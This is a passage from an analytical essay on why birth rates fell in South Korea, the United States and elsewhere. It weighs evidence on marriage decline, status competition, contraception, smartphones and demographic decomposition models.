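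Later childbearing explains part of South Korea's low birth rate, because delay lowers the yearly rate for a time. Women who gave birth there in 2025 were 33.8 years old on average. The decline in marriage probably explains more, since few South Korean children are born outside marriage. If married women still had 1.9 children on average and single women had none, a lifetime average of 0.8 would mean that 58 per cent of women never married. The real figure is likely to be lower, because married couples are also having fewer children. Still, tutoring fees for a second child can't be the main concern of people who have no partner. Fewer people are forming couples in other rich countries too.

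The Korea Times' *Childbirths rise 13.6% in May* (2026) attributes the recent recovery in births partly to couples who married after the pandemic and partly to government efforts. The statistics ministry also mentions more positive attitudes to having children and a growing number of people in their thirties. Having more people in their thirties raises the number of births but has little effect on the fertility rate, which adjusts for the number of women at each age. The recovery may not last, because marriages in September were 11.7 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026).

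Marriage is a proximate determinant of fertility, so its decline still needs explaining. The cause could be competition for status, if young people put off marrying until they have the right degree and the right job, or it could be expensive housing. Couples need somewhere to live before they have any children, so high rents explain delayed marriage and childlessness better than tutoring fees do. Seoul has the country's lowest birth rate, but it has both very expensive housing and fierce competition over schooling, so comparing it with other regions can't separate their effects.

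Housing costs may partly reflect competition for status. Kim and colleagues cite American evidence that poor people spend a larger share of their income on housing when they live near high earners. When parents pay extra to live near good schools and hagwons, part of their housing cost is also spending on education.

Long working hours also make raising children harder, because parents who get home at nine have little time for them. In the survey data, parents spent an average of only 5.7 hours a week with each child under 18. The model treats the time each child needs as fixed, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if employers sent people home earlier.

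Sunha Myong, JungJae Park and Junjian Yi put more weight on gender roles. Mothers are expected to do most of the childcare, which costs families more in lost earnings as women's wages rise. They estimated that removing this norm would raise fertility by 11.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues included the same cost in their model and estimated an increase of only 2.9 per cent. Part of the difference may be generational, because Myong and colleagues studied women born between 1945 and 1970.

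Kim and colleagues point out that the norm of wives doing most of the housework has weakened while births have fallen. In 2008 about 70 per cent of people in their thirties thought housework was mainly the wife's job, and by 2022 only about 20 per cent did. In a 2017 survey about the causes of low birth rates, 43 per cent of respondents named the financial burden of raising a child as the main cause, and 4.3 per cent named the unequal division of housework and childcare.

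This evidence against gender roles as a cause is weaker than it looks. Opinions about housework can change faster than who does it, and a woman who expects an equal marriage may be less willing to accept an unequal one. The "financial burden" could also include the wages a mother loses when she leaves her job. Tutoring is the best-measured of these causes for couples deciding whether to have one, two or three children, but housing, work and gender roles may matter more for whether people become couples.

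The same competition may also reduce births outside South Korea. Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) study a wider group of countries using the idea that parents compare their children with other people's.

### Status, sex and children in Québec

In most social species, higher-ranking males father more young. That would explain why people evolved a desire for status, but high-status men in rich countries don't have more children than other men. In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), the anthropologist Daniel Pérusse asked whether status still leads to more sex.

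Pérusse surveyed 433 French-speaking men in Québec about their sex lives and estimated how many conceptions each would have caused without contraception. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, gives the formula:

potential conceptions = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*P*</sup>]

where *p* is the chance of conception each time a couple have sex, *P* is the number of times the man had sex with a given partner, and the sum runs over all his partners in the period. Suppose *p* is 3 per cent. A man who has sex 100 times with one woman is credited with 0.95 conceptions, because she can't conceive again while she is pregnant. A man who has sex 20 times with each of five women is credited with 2.28.

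After controlling for age, Pérusse found a correlation of 0.00 between a man's status and his number of children. The correlation between status and potential conceptions was 0.16 for the whole sample and 0.63 for unmarried men in their thirties. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would still have more children if it weren't for contraception and monogamy.

The overall correlation is weak, at 0.16, so status accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in potential conceptions. In the abstract, Pérusse puts the share at "as much as 62%", but that figure presumably comes from a small subgroup, and some subgroups had only 8 or 14 men. Pérusse also calls the sample representative in the abstract, whereas Kanazawa describes it as acquaintances of students at two universities.

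Kanazawa repeated the test with national surveys of Americans from 1988 to 1996, which avoids the problems with the earlier sample. Men with higher incomes reported slightly more partners and more frequent sex, but had no more children. The effect was again small. Among unmarried men, those whose income was one standard deviation higher reported only about 0.09 of a standard deviation more partners over five years. Both studies also rely on men's own accounts, and successful men may be more likely to boast.

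A bigger problem is that nobody knows how these men would have behaved without contraception. Many of their partners would have been less willing to sleep with them if they risked pregnancy each time, as some English couples in the 1930s avoided sex for that reason. The studies are reasonable evidence that status still brings men a little more sex, but poor evidence of how many children it would bring them without contraception.

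In Québec, the men's drive led to sex, and contraception could break the link between status and births by preventing that sex from producing children. The South Korean parents who pay for hagwons already have a partner and at least one child. Their pursuit of status uses up money they could have spent on raising another child, which would reduce births even if contraceptives had not improved since the 1960s.

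### When rank could have paid

Selection might have preserved a desire for status, even one strong enough to reduce family size, if high-ranking families were more likely to survive disasters, as James Boone and Karen Kessler argued.

Whether this works depends on how often disasters come. Suppose couples in one line raise three children each and couples in another raise two, which keeps them rich enough to hold their rank. The larger line grows by half in each generation compared with the smaller one. Now suppose a famine kills nine in ten of the larger line and two in ten of the smaller, so that members of the smaller line are eight times as likely to survive. The smaller line comes out ahead if

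1.5<sup>*k*</sup> < 8

where *k* is the number of generations between famines. That holds for five generations (7.6) but not for six (11.4). With a disaster of this kind every century or so, putting rank before family size would have raised fitness. With one every 200 years, it would have lowered it.

The survival figures are invented, and a gap that large is a strong assumption. The argument also fits farming societies, where families could pass on land and rank, better than the foraging bands in which people spent most of their evolutionary history. Where higher rank simply led to more surviving children, selection could have favoured a desire for rank even without disasters. Either way, the Uppsala records show no sign that the descendants of small families catch up under modern conditions.

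### Planning in pursuit of status

A couple are planning explicitly if they add up the hagwon fees, decide they can give only one child a good start, and stop at one. Kim and colleagues' model assumes that all couples reason roughly like this, so its fit to the data is not evidence that they do. Couples do seem to respond to incentives when they plan their marriages. When marriages fell in September 2026, the statistics ministry said couples were delaying registration, partly because the government had promised newlyweds financial support from the following year. But other couples may end up with one child or none without choosing to, because they waited too long.

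The couple's plan doesn't explain why they want their child to be ahead of other children. Kim and colleagues note that private education pays off less in South Korea than in other countries, so the spending seems to come more from a desire for status than from a calculation of returns. But if good universities have a fixed number of places, even parents who don't care about status have to outspend their neighbours to get their child in. Kim and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right.

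Many parents are probably influenced by both an evolved drive and deliberate planning. The drive can make them want a successful child, and when they plan, they can see that having fewer children is one of the cheapest ways to raise one. Adding places at the best universities would show whether the drive or the planning matters more. Parents who only wanted a place for their child could then compete less, while those who wanted their child to come out ahead would find something else to compete over.

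## Rich countries since 2008: fewer couples, less sex and fewer unplanned births

American birth rates fell later and less than South Korea's. The total fertility rate was still 2.12 in 2007, according to *Demographic Drivers of the Post-Recessionary Fertility Decline* (2024), and had dropped to 1.64 by 2020. The general fertility rate (births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44) fell from about 69 in 2007 to 53.1 in 2025, the latest figure in the CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026).

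A deep recession began in late 2007. Births usually fall in recessions and recover afterwards, but this time they kept falling through the long expansion of the 2010s. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) reports that between 2007 and 2024 the birth rate fell by 70 per cent at ages 15 to 19 and 47 per cent at ages 20 to 24, but by only 7 per cent at 30 to 34. At 35 to 39 it rose by 14 per cent.

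The drop in teenage pregnancy explains less of this decline than the percentages suggest, because teenagers had fewer births to begin with. The Institute for Family Studies' *US Fertility Decline Is Not Due to the Drop in Teen Pregnancies* estimates that births at ages 15 to 20 account for about a quarter of the fall among women up to age 32.

### Fewer couples

Chiocchio and Garstenauer (2026), in *Fewer Couples, Fewer Births*, calculated how many children an American woman would have if she were married from 20 to 44 and gave birth at the rate of married women. The number was about 3.1 in both 2005 and 2020, but the share of women aged 20 to 44 who were married fell from 53 to 45 per cent.

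To measure how much this mattered, they used a method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. It splits a change in births into a part due to fewer women living with a partner and a part due to changed birth rates among women with and without one. The first part is

5 × Σ (change in the share of women in a couple × gap in yearly birth rates)

where the gap is between women in couples and other women, averaged over the two dates. The sum runs over five-year age groups, and the 5 is there because a woman spends five years in each. Suppose that women of 25 to 29 have 0.15 births a year if they live with a partner and 0.04 if they don't. If the share in couples falls by 10 percentage points, the total fertility rate falls by 5 × 0.10 × 0.11, or about 0.06 of a child.

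The table gives the changes in children per woman between 2005 and 2020, counting couples who live together without marrying.

| Age | US: fewer couples | US: changed birth rates | Norway: fewer couples | Norway: changed birth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | −0.06 | −0.19 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| 25–29 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| 30–34 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| 35–39 | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
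| 40–44 | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| All (rounded separately) | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.26 |

The decline in couples accounts for about two-fifths of the fall in births in both countries. The share could be higher in Norway, because the survey overstates how far births fell there. When Chiocchio and Garstenauer rescaled the survey to match official statistics, the total fall shrank to 0.33, while the part due to fewer couples stayed at 0.19.

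This accounting does not establish that being single caused the missing births. Somebody who doesn't want children has less reason to move in with a partner. Some couples also move in together because the woman is pregnant, and the surveys did not record whether she had a partner until after the birth. Both would make living together look more important than it is. The steady 3.1 for married women may also be misleading, because if people who don't want children increasingly stay single, those who still marry will be unusually keen to have them.

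The same calculation for Japan would probably give marriage a larger role, because hardly anyone there has children outside it.

### Later births, or none

American women in their twenties had 0.41 fewer children in 2020 than in 2005, while those aged 30 to 44 had 0.08 more (see table), so gains at later ages made up for about a fifth of the loss. In Norway, gains at later ages made up for almost none of the loss among women in their twenties.

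These are different women, though, and those who were 25 in 2020 still had well over a decade to have children. Women who were in their early twenties during the recession give some idea of what to expect. They reached their early thirties between 2017 and 2020, when birth rates at that age were falling. Some may be catching up even later. In 2025 birth rates rose slightly among women over 30 and fell by 6 per cent among those aged 20 to 24, according to NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026).

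Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, followed women by year of birth and found that childlessness had risen at every age they could observe, while completed families had become smaller. Chiocchio and Garstenauer cite work by Geruso and Spears which found that parents stopping at fewer children, as well as childlessness, often substantially reduced the average number of children.

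Couples who wait to have children are more likely to be unable to conceive, but a general decline in the ability to conceive can't explain much of the fall in American birth rates. Rates rose among women in their late thirties and fell sharply among women in their early twenties, who have less trouble conceiving.

### When a birth counts as unintended

The US government's National Survey of Family Growth asks mothers how much they wanted a pregnancy just before they became pregnant, on a scale from 0 to 10. *The Great Recession's Baby-less Recovery*, by Buckles, Guldi and Schmidt, classes a birth as unwanted if the answer was below five, and as mistimed if the mother wanted a baby but had this one at least two years too soon. Both kinds count as unintended, and together they made up almost 36 per cent of births in 2005–06. A woman who wanted two children and had two could still have had an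 unintended birth, for example if she had the first at 19 but had hoped to wait until 25.

The survey covers too few births to show reliable changes from year to year. Buckles and colleagues used it to estimate how the chance that a birth was unintended varied with the mother's age, marital status, ethnicity, earlier births and whether she lived in a metropolitan area. They then applied those estimates to the birth certificates of nearly every baby in the country. They estimated that unintended births fell by 22 per cent between 2007 and 2019, and intended births by 8.5 per cent. Unintended births accounted for 57 per cent of the total fall. Intended births recovered after the recession, until about 2016.

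Most of these mothers were not asked whether they had wanted a baby. The estimated share of births that were unintended fell almost entirely because mothers were getting older, so the finding partly restates the fact that young women had fewer babies. The share of the fall in births attributed to unintended births also depends on the method. According to NBER's *Unintended Births and Fertility Trends in the US since 1991* (2019), it was 64 per cent for 2007 to 2016, but an earlier paper by the same economists put it at one-third.

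The fall in unintended births is more certain than how much it contributed to the decline in the birth rate. In the survey itself, the proportion of women who reported an unintended birth in the previous three years fell from 7.2 per cent in 2006–10 to 5.8 per cent in 2017–19.

The decline was mainly in births that women did not want, or did not want yet, which suggests that people got better at avoiding these births while wanting about as many children as before. If people had simply come to want smaller families, intended births should have led the decline. The number of further children that women in the survey wanted did stay flat, and it rose among the quarter of women most likely to have an unintended birth. Abortion also became rarer in that group, so it does not explain the fall in unintended births.

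### Contraception or less sex

Buckles and colleagues estimated how much three changes contributed to the fall in unintended births among those higher-risk women, but their estimates depend heavily on which survey they used as the end point.

| Share of the fall since 2006–10 due to | Up to 2015–17 | Up to 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Less frequent sex | 36% | 71% |
| More effective contraception | 21% | 5% |
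| Changes in women's age and background | 19% | 21% |

The first column is probably the better guide, because the survey asked about sex in the past four weeks but births in the past three years. Most of the drop in sex appeared only in the last survey, too late to explain much of the fall in births which that survey recorded.

Even 36 per cent may be too high, because Buckles and colleagues assumed that births fall in proportion to how often people have sex. Henderson's figures for the London lottery couples imply that having sex half as often cuts the chance of conceiving by 38 per cent, not 50.

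The main change in contraception was that young women switched from pills and condoms to implants and intrauterine devices, which work for years. Unlike the pill in the 1960s, they keep working when a couple are careless. In 2009 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists began recommending them as a first choice for all women. Doctors had previously offered them mostly to mothers. More young women also gained health insurance that covered these devices.

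Myers and Hooper give figures from the same survey by age, which suggest that teenagers and older women avoided births in different ways.

| Age | Had sex in the past month, 2002 | 2017–19 | Had recent sex without contraception, 2002 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 24% | 25% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| 25–29 | 75% | 61% | 19.2% | 14.1% |
| 30–34 | 75% | 65% | 19.2% | 13.8% |

Teenagers had as much sex as before but were much more careful about contraception. Among women aged 25 to 29, the share having sex fell by 19 per cent, while the share of those women who went without contraception fell by about 10 per cent (from 25.6 to 23.1 per cent). Among women aged 30 to 34, the two shares fell by 13 and 17 per cent respectively. Some women go without contraception because they are trying for a baby, so part of the change at these ages may be that fewer were trying.

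Another national survey found a similar trend among young men. The share of men aged 18 to 24 who reported having had no sex in the past year rose from 19 per cent in 2000–02 to 31 per cent in 2016–18.

People who live alone generally have less sex, so the decline in sex overlaps with the decline in couples. The two-fifths from one calculation and the 36 per cent from another can't be added together.

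### Weaker drives or new substitutes

People might be having less sex because they want it less, or because they now satisfy the same desire in other ways. As in Iran, the change was too quick to be genetic, so any weakening of desire must have come from people's circumstances. Poor mental health is one possible cause. Among Americans aged 20 to 24, the share with symptoms of serious psychological distress rose from 2.6 per cent in 2007 to 7.4 per cent in 2024.

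The share of Americans aged 30 to 34 who said they had watched an X-rated film in the past year rose from 30 per cent in 2000 to 52 per cent in 2018, which suggests that sexual interest has not simply faded. The rise doesn't establish that pornography replaced partners, since people may watch more of it because they are single.

A third possibility is that young people go out less and so meet fewer potential partners, even if their sexual desire has not changed. Between 2003 and 2024, the time that people aged 20 to 24 spent with friends fell from 107 minutes a day to 49.

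Smartphones could have contributed to all of this, but so could many other changes in the same years. To isolate the effect of the iPhone, Myers and Hooper used the fact that Americans could use it only on the AT&T network from June 2007 until February 2011. They compared 914 counties where AT&T's mobile broadband reached more than 90 per cent of people with 1,399 where it reached fewer than 10 per cent. Using two methods to make the counties comparable, they estimated that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5 to 8.0 per cent at ages 15 to 19 and by 3.2 to 6.6 per cent at ages 20 to 24. They attribute 33 to 52 per cent of the fall in the general fertility rate between 2007 and 2011 to the iPhone.

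In the counties AT&T covered, 66 per cent of people lived in urban areas, compared with 28 per cent in the others. One of the two methods adjusts for this difference by giving more weight to the uncovered counties most like the covered ones, but so few are similar that the comparison is based on the equivalent of 77 counties. The demographer Jenn Dowd objects in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* that the housing crash hit urban areas especially hard in the same years. If the crash lowered births more in cities, some of the fall that the study attributes to the iPhone would be due to the recession.

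Myers and Hooper partly answer this by repeating the comparison with the networks of Verizon and Sprint, which had no smartphones of this kind until late 2009. Coverage by these networks made no difference to births among women under 25 in 2008 and 2009. By 2011, when both had sold Android phones for long enough to affect births, teenage births had fallen where they had coverage. ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026) presents this as evidence that the phone mattered and not the network.

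It makes a general effect of mobile coverage unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that the recession was worse in AT&T's counties. Dowd suggests testing this by checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts foreclosures.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In May 2011, about 14 per cent of women and 15 per cent of men aged 20 to 24 in covered areas had an iPhone. If people paired up at random, the chance that at least one partner had one was

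1 − (0.86 × 0.85) = 0.27

The estimated fall in births in 2011 is 3.7 to 10.1 per cent across all women of that age. If only pairs with an iPhone were affected, their births would have had to fall by 14 to 37 per cent. Myers and Hooper reply that a phone can affect people who don't own one, for example if their friends stop organising parties. But Instagram did not launch until October 2010, and early iPhones were too slow for much video. The study also found no effect among Black women, which is hard to explain if phones generally keep people apart.

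Phones may well have reduced births somewhat, but this study is too weak to show by how much. Even if its estimates are right, phones reduced births by 2 or 3 per 1,000 women by 2011, out of a total fall of about 16 by 2025. Phones could have had larger effects later, when nearly everyone had one, but by then there were no counties without coverage left for comparison. Birth rates can also fall very low without smartphones. Japan's had dropped below replacement by the 1980s, according to figures in NBER's *Declining Fertility in Wealthy Nations*.

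### Whether priorities have changed

Birth rates have fallen in nearly all rich countries, including Norway, where parents get long paid leave and cheap childcare. Kearney and Levine argue that short-term changes in incomes or prices can't explain such a widespread decline. They think parenthood has become less central to what adults want from life, and that this change, which they call "shifting priorities", matters more than any recent shock. Their model extends Becker's by adding social norms and the growing range of other ways to live.

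This could be true even though American women wanted as many children in 2019 as in 2006. A woman can want two children and also want a degree, a secure job and a flat before having them. If those become more important to her, she may still tell an interviewer that she wants two children but end up with one. Surveys of desired family size would miss the change.

That also makes the theory hard to test. If the only sign that priorities have shifted is that people have fewer children, the shift doesn't explain anything. We would need to know how people rank children against other goals, and whether those who rank them lower go on to have fewer.

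The evidence that women want fewer children is stronger for recent years. Intended births in the United States began to fall after 2016, and by 2017–19 women at low risk of an unintended birth wanted slightly fewer children than before. According to NPR, a September 2026 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found that women in their late teens and twenties are "dramatically less likely to want children" than earlier generations. Some may change their minds, but the American decline seems to have begun mostly with unintended births and since spread to births that women would once have planned.

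### Fewer children than people wanted

A country's average number of children per woman can match what women want even if many of them have more or fewer than they want. Suppose 100 women want two children each. Some don't find a partner or wait too long, so 30 of the 200 wanted births never happen. Other women have 30 births they did not want, so the average is still two. If better contraception then prevents all the unwanted births, the average falls to 1.7, although nobody wants fewer children than before.

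Something like this may have happened in the United States. In 2011–14, its rate of unintended pregnancy was almost twice that of northern or western Europe. Buckles and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why Americans had more children than Europeans despite less state support. As unintended births become rarer, they no longer make up for the children that other people wanted but did not have. The example exaggerates the effect, because many unintended births are only mistimed, and a woman who avoids one may have the child later.

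Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, gives one reason why people fall short. Men gain more than women from keeping traditional roles at home. A woman with a career who doubts that a husband would do his share may decide not to have children, or may put them off for too long. Goldin concludes that such matching problems have reduced births. They may also be a reason why there are fewer couples.

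People who have fewer children than they wanted are hard to count, because the number they want changes over time. NPR spoke to Sarah Harris, who had her first child at 37, lost her job four months later and decided that one was enough, partly because of the cost. She thinks she might have had more in another era. If she were surveyed today, she might say she wants one child, and would then appear to have the family she wanted.

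Other people never change how many children they hope to have. A woman might put off having children until she finishes her degree, then until she has a permanent job, then until she meets someone she trusts, and find at 42 that she can't conceive. She chose each delay and used contraception deliberately, but didn't intend to be childless. She looks the same in birth statistics as a woman who never wanted children.

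## How much of the decline planning explains

In most of the large falls in births since the eighteenth century, couples were deliberately avoiding having children. It is harder to say why, or how much difference new contraceptives made. The table compares the main cases on these three questions. Some entries are shares of a decline and others are children per woman, so they can't be meaningfully averaged.

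| Case | Through deliberate birth control | Due to new or easier access | Due to changed wants and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, from about 1760 | Nearly all | Almost none | Unclear at first; about 0.5 of a child from the inheritance law of 1793 |
| England and Wales, from 1877 | Most | Very little before the 1920s | Probably a lot, but nobody has measured it |
| United States, up to 1940 | Most | Little; clinics caused 5–8% of the fall | Probably most |
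| United States, births to married women, 1955–66 | Most | Up to about 40%, from the pill | Probably most of the rest |
| Romania, after the ban ended in December 1989 | Nearly all | Most of the sudden fall in 1990; the ban had added at most about 0.5 of a child | Little of the sudden fall |
| Matlab, from 1977 | Most | 14–23% fewer lifetime births, from contraceptives and home visits together | Hard to separate from the visits |
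| Burkina Faso, from 2018 | No clear fall in births | At most about 0.4 of a child from free contraception | Attempts to change beliefs had no effect on births |
| South Korea, since 1990 | Unclear, because marriage declined too | Very little | Probably most; perhaps 0.5 of a child per couple from competition over schooling |
| United States, since 2007 | Unclear; about two-fifths went with fewer couples | Some, from implants and intrauterine devices | No reliable figure |

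In France, as Guinnane points out, a marriage boom in the middle of the nineteenth century partly offset the fall in births within marriage. Deliberate birth control therefore prevented more births than the total decline suggests. In England, changes in marriage added to the decline, as the share of women still unmarried in their late twenties rose from 37 per cent in 1871 to 44 per cent in 1911.

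The older cases show that couples could go from five or more births to about two without the pill. Karra and Wilde (2023), in *Economic Foundations of Contraceptive Transitions*, note that the total fertility rate in the United States was already 2.17 in 1935. They suggest that declines may have two phases. Later marriage and traditional methods might reduce births from seven or more to between three and five, with modern contraception mattering more after that. But their American figure doesn't fit this pattern well, because fertility was already close to replacement level before the pill.

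Access to birth control mattered a great deal in Romania, where couples already wanted small families and had few legal ways to limit them. It mattered little in Burkina Faso, where women wanted six children and could already buy contraceptives.

### From a biological maximum to actual births

Demographers have a formula for measuring how much each proximate determinant reduces births. Bongaarts (2015), in *Modeling the fertility impact of the proximate determinants*, updated a version he had devised in the 1970s:

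TFR = *C*<sub>m</sub> × *C*<sub>c</sub> × *C*<sub>i</sub> × *C*<sub>a</sub> × TF

TF, the total fecundity rate, is the average number of births a woman would have if none of the four factors reduced it. It is typically about 15. Each *C* is an index between 0 and 1, and a lower value means the factor prevents more births.

- ***C*<sub>m</sub>, sexual exposure,** would be 1 if all women were at risk of pregnancy throughout their fertile years. Bongaarts counts women who are married or living with a partner, and others who show signs of being sexually active, such as using contraception.
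- ***C*<sub>c</sub>, contraception,** falls as more women use contraception and as their methods become more effective.
- ***C*<sub>i</sub>, postpartum infertility,** equals 20/(18.5 + *i*), where *i* is the average number of months after a birth in which a woman can't conceive, because she is breastfeeding or abstaining from sex.
- ***C*<sub>a</sub>, abortion,** falls as abortions become more common. An abortion prevents less than one birth, because the woman can soon conceive again. Bongaarts puts the number at 14/(18.5 + *i*), which is about a half when *i* is 9 months.

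Niger had one of the highest birth rates in the world in 2012, while Colombia's in 2010 was about replacement level.

| | Niger, 2012 | Colombia, 2010 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual exposure | 0.88 | 0.65 | 24% |
| Contraception | 0.94 | 0.40 | 68% |
| Postpartum infertility | 0.59 | 0.72 | −16% |
| Abortion | 0.96 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Total fecundity | 16.2 | 14.1 | 11% |
| Total fertility rate | 7.6 | 2.1 | 100% |

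Multiplying the published values gives each country's birth rate:

- **Niger:** 0.88 × 0.94 × 0.59 × 0.96 × 16.2 = 7.6
- **Colombia:** 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.72 × 0.82 × 14.1 = 2.2 (the published figure is 2.1 because the indices are rounded)

The last column of the table is calculated from these values. The indices are multiplied together, so their effects add up only as logarithms. Contraception's share, for example, is ln(0.94/0.40) divided by ln(7.59/2.16), or 68 per cent. Contraception and abortion together account for about four-fifths of the gap.

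Postpartum infertility has a negative share because it reduces births more in Niger than in Colombia. The index implies that women in Niger could not conceive for about 15 months after a birth, compared with 9 months in Colombia. In Burkina Faso in 2010, this index was 0.55 and the contraception index was 0.88, so breastfeeding and abstinence after births prevented far more births than contraception did. Some couples may have abstained deliberately to space their children, but the formula does not count this as birth control.

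Other countries reached low birth rates in different ways. Cambodia had 3.1 births per woman in 2010, and its sexual exposure index was only 0.50. The same calculation attributes about 62 per cent of its gap with Niger to sexual exposure, and only about half to contraception and abortion together. (Postpartum infertility again has a negative share.)

These percentages are less precise than they look. Bongaarts infers total fecundity, which nobody measures directly, by dividing the actual birth rate by the four indices, so the formula is guaranteed to fit. His estimates range from 10.8 in Nepal to 19.2 in Zambia. When he used the average of 15.4 for all 36 countries, the formula's errors had a standard deviation of 0.6 births per woman. It predicted 3.7 births per woman in Nepal, where the actual rate was 2.6.

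Some of the variation in fecundity may be real, since couples in some countries have sex less often. The formula counts all married women as fully exposed to pregnancy. If English couples in the 1930s had sex less often to avoid a baby, but did not describe this as contraception, the formula would make them look less fecund. Bongaarts also had no reliable abortion figures for most countries and used regional estimates. Ortega and Sánchez Páez (2020), in *The Proximate Determinants of Fertility*, object that the method imputes each factor's effect from national indicators instead of estimating it from the data.

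### The channel and the reason

Even a perfectly measured contraception index could not show why people used contraception. Suppose women in one country used to want six children and now want two, while women in another always wanted two but have only just gained access to the pill. Both countries could have an index of 0.40, although births fell in the first because women wanted fewer children and in the second because they could get the pill. Kohler similarly criticizes the framework for not explaining where the customs that limit births come from or how they change.

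Profamilia, a family planning organisation founded in Colombia in 1965, offered subsidised contraceptives and reached different places at different times. The economist Grant Miller used these differences in timing to estimate that it reduced lifetime births by about 5 per cent, or a third of a child per woman. Contraception can account for two-thirds of the gap in birth rates between Colombia and Niger even though Profamilia's effect was small, because many couples would have found contraceptives elsewhere or used another method without it.

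The index puts a rough limit on the role of planning, because couples who plan a small family usually carry out the plan through contraception or abortion. But they can also do it by marrying late, which the index counts under sexual exposure, and many couples who use contraception have no particular family size in mind.

### Models of norms and incentives

To identify the causes of the decline, economists model how couples choose how many children to have, then rerun the model with one cause removed. De Silva and Tenreyro (2020) used this approach in *The fall in global fertility* to study the rapid decline in poorer countries since the 1960s. The American Economic Association's *Promoting smaller families* (2020) notes that ordinary economic development does not easily explain why Nepal and Bangladesh now have birth rates similar to France's. By the mid-1970s, 40 countries with 58 per cent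 of the world's population had policies to reduce family size. One common billboard showed a small family keeping dry under an umbrella while a large family got soaked.

In the model, parents care about how many children they have and how well educated they are, and dislike having more or fewer than the social norm. The norm is

*w* × previous generation's fertility + (1 − *w*) × replacement fertility

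where *w* is the weight people give to how many children their parents' generation had. De Silva and Tenreyro assume that *w* falls as governments spend more on family planning programmes, since most of these programmes recommended having two children. To take invented numbers, if the previous generation had six children each and replacement is two, the norm is 5.6 when *w* is 0.9 and 4 when *w* is 0.5.

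The 2017 working paper, *The Large Fall in Global Fertility*, starts from conditions in developing countries in 1960 and gives three results:

- Without any norm, births fall only a little.
- With a norm that changes by itself as each generation has fewer children, they fall twice as far, but still much less than they really did.
- With programmes that also change the norm, the decline is considerably faster and larger.

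The published version likewise concludes that births would have fallen much more gradually without the programmes.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed link between spending and norms. If governments spent more where people were already coming to favour small families, the model would overstate the programmes' effect. Television may have changed attitudes too. Most programmes also supplied contraceptives, which makes it hard to separate the effect of promoting small families from the effect of making contraception available.

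Studies of immigrants provide some independent evidence that norms affect births. *Low Fertility Around the World* (Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum, 2026) reviews studies of immigrants and their daughters, who have access to the same contraceptives as their neighbours and face roughly the same prices. Among American women with foreign-born parents, those whose fathers came from a country with one more birth per woman had about 0.2 more children. Two German studies of immigrants estimated the effect at 0.5 and 0.15, and the lower estimate came from the study that allowed for lasting differences between countries of origin. These effects are real but fairly small. The estimates cover only the norms that migrants bring with them, so they may miss norms that people pick up from their new neighbours.

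Other models explain the decline with different causes. *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice* (Hannusch and Yum, 2026) describes one by Matthew Delventhal and colleagues, in which new production methods and medical knowledge spread from Britain. More children survive and education pays better, so parents have fewer children and educate them more. This model reproduces when births fell in different countries and the faster pace of later declines. De Silva and Tenreyro found that similar forces were not enough to explain the decline. Models with different causes can fit much of the same history, so a good fit is only weak evidence that a model has the causes right.

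### A model of access in Kenya

Cavalcanti, Kocharkov and Santos (2021), in *Family Planning and Development*, built a model to estimate the effect of access to birth control. They fitted it to Kenya in 2008, so its estimates may not apply elsewhere. Couples in the model aim for a certain number of children but may also have accidental pregnancies. They can pay for contraception to reduce this risk, or for an abortion afterwards.

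The table shows births per woman from the 2020 working paper under three levels of access. In the last column, couples keep choosing how many children to aim for as they did in the original model.

| | Couples can change their aim | Couples keep their original aim |
|---|---|---|
| No contraception or abortion | 6.07 | 6.88 |
| Kenya as modelled | 5.54 | 5.54 |
| Perfect control over births | 5.16 | 4.50 |

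Couples who expect unplanned births aim for fewer children. In the model of Kenya as it was, couples aimed for about 4.6 children and had another 0.9 by accident. With perfect control they would aim for 5.16, because they could be sure of having no more than that. Going from no access to perfect control reduces births by 0.9 per couple if couples can change the number they aim for, and by 2.4 if they can't.

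The smaller number is the better estimate of what would happen in practice. The larger one measures only the effect of preventing accidental pregnancies, and is closer to a simple count of unwanted births.

Cavalcanti and colleagues chose values for 18 unknown quantities in their model to match 22 facts about Kenya. In the model, women had 0.9 more children than they wanted, but Kenyan women actually had about 1.2 more. Because the model understates this gap, the researchers regard their estimates of what family planning can do as lower bounds.

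The model may also overestimate the effect of free contraception. Price is almost the only thing that stops couples in the model from using contraception, so they all use it once it is free, and births fall by 7 per cent. In a trial in Burkina Faso, making contraception free did not increase its use. The result might differ in Kenya, but it suggests that fear of side effects, distance and disapproval matter more than the model assumes.

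### Dividing credit between two causes

The results for Kenya depend on what else can change, and a similar problem arises when two causes strengthen each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women in some country average 6 births each. If couples became able to plan but had no new reason to want fewer children, births would fall to 5. If the incentives changed but couples had no better way to plan, births would fall to 5.5. If both happened, births would fall to 2.

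| Which change we count first | Credited to planning | Credited to incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (6 → 5 → 2) | 1 | 3 |
| Incentives (6 → 5.5 → 2) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two | 2.25 | 1.75 |

Planning therefore accounts for anywhere from a quarter to seven-eighths of the four-birth decline, depending on the method of attribution. Better data would not narrow the range. Acting separately, the two changes would prevent a combined total of only 1.5 births. The other 2.5 are prevented only when both changes happen, so there is no unique way to divide them between the two.

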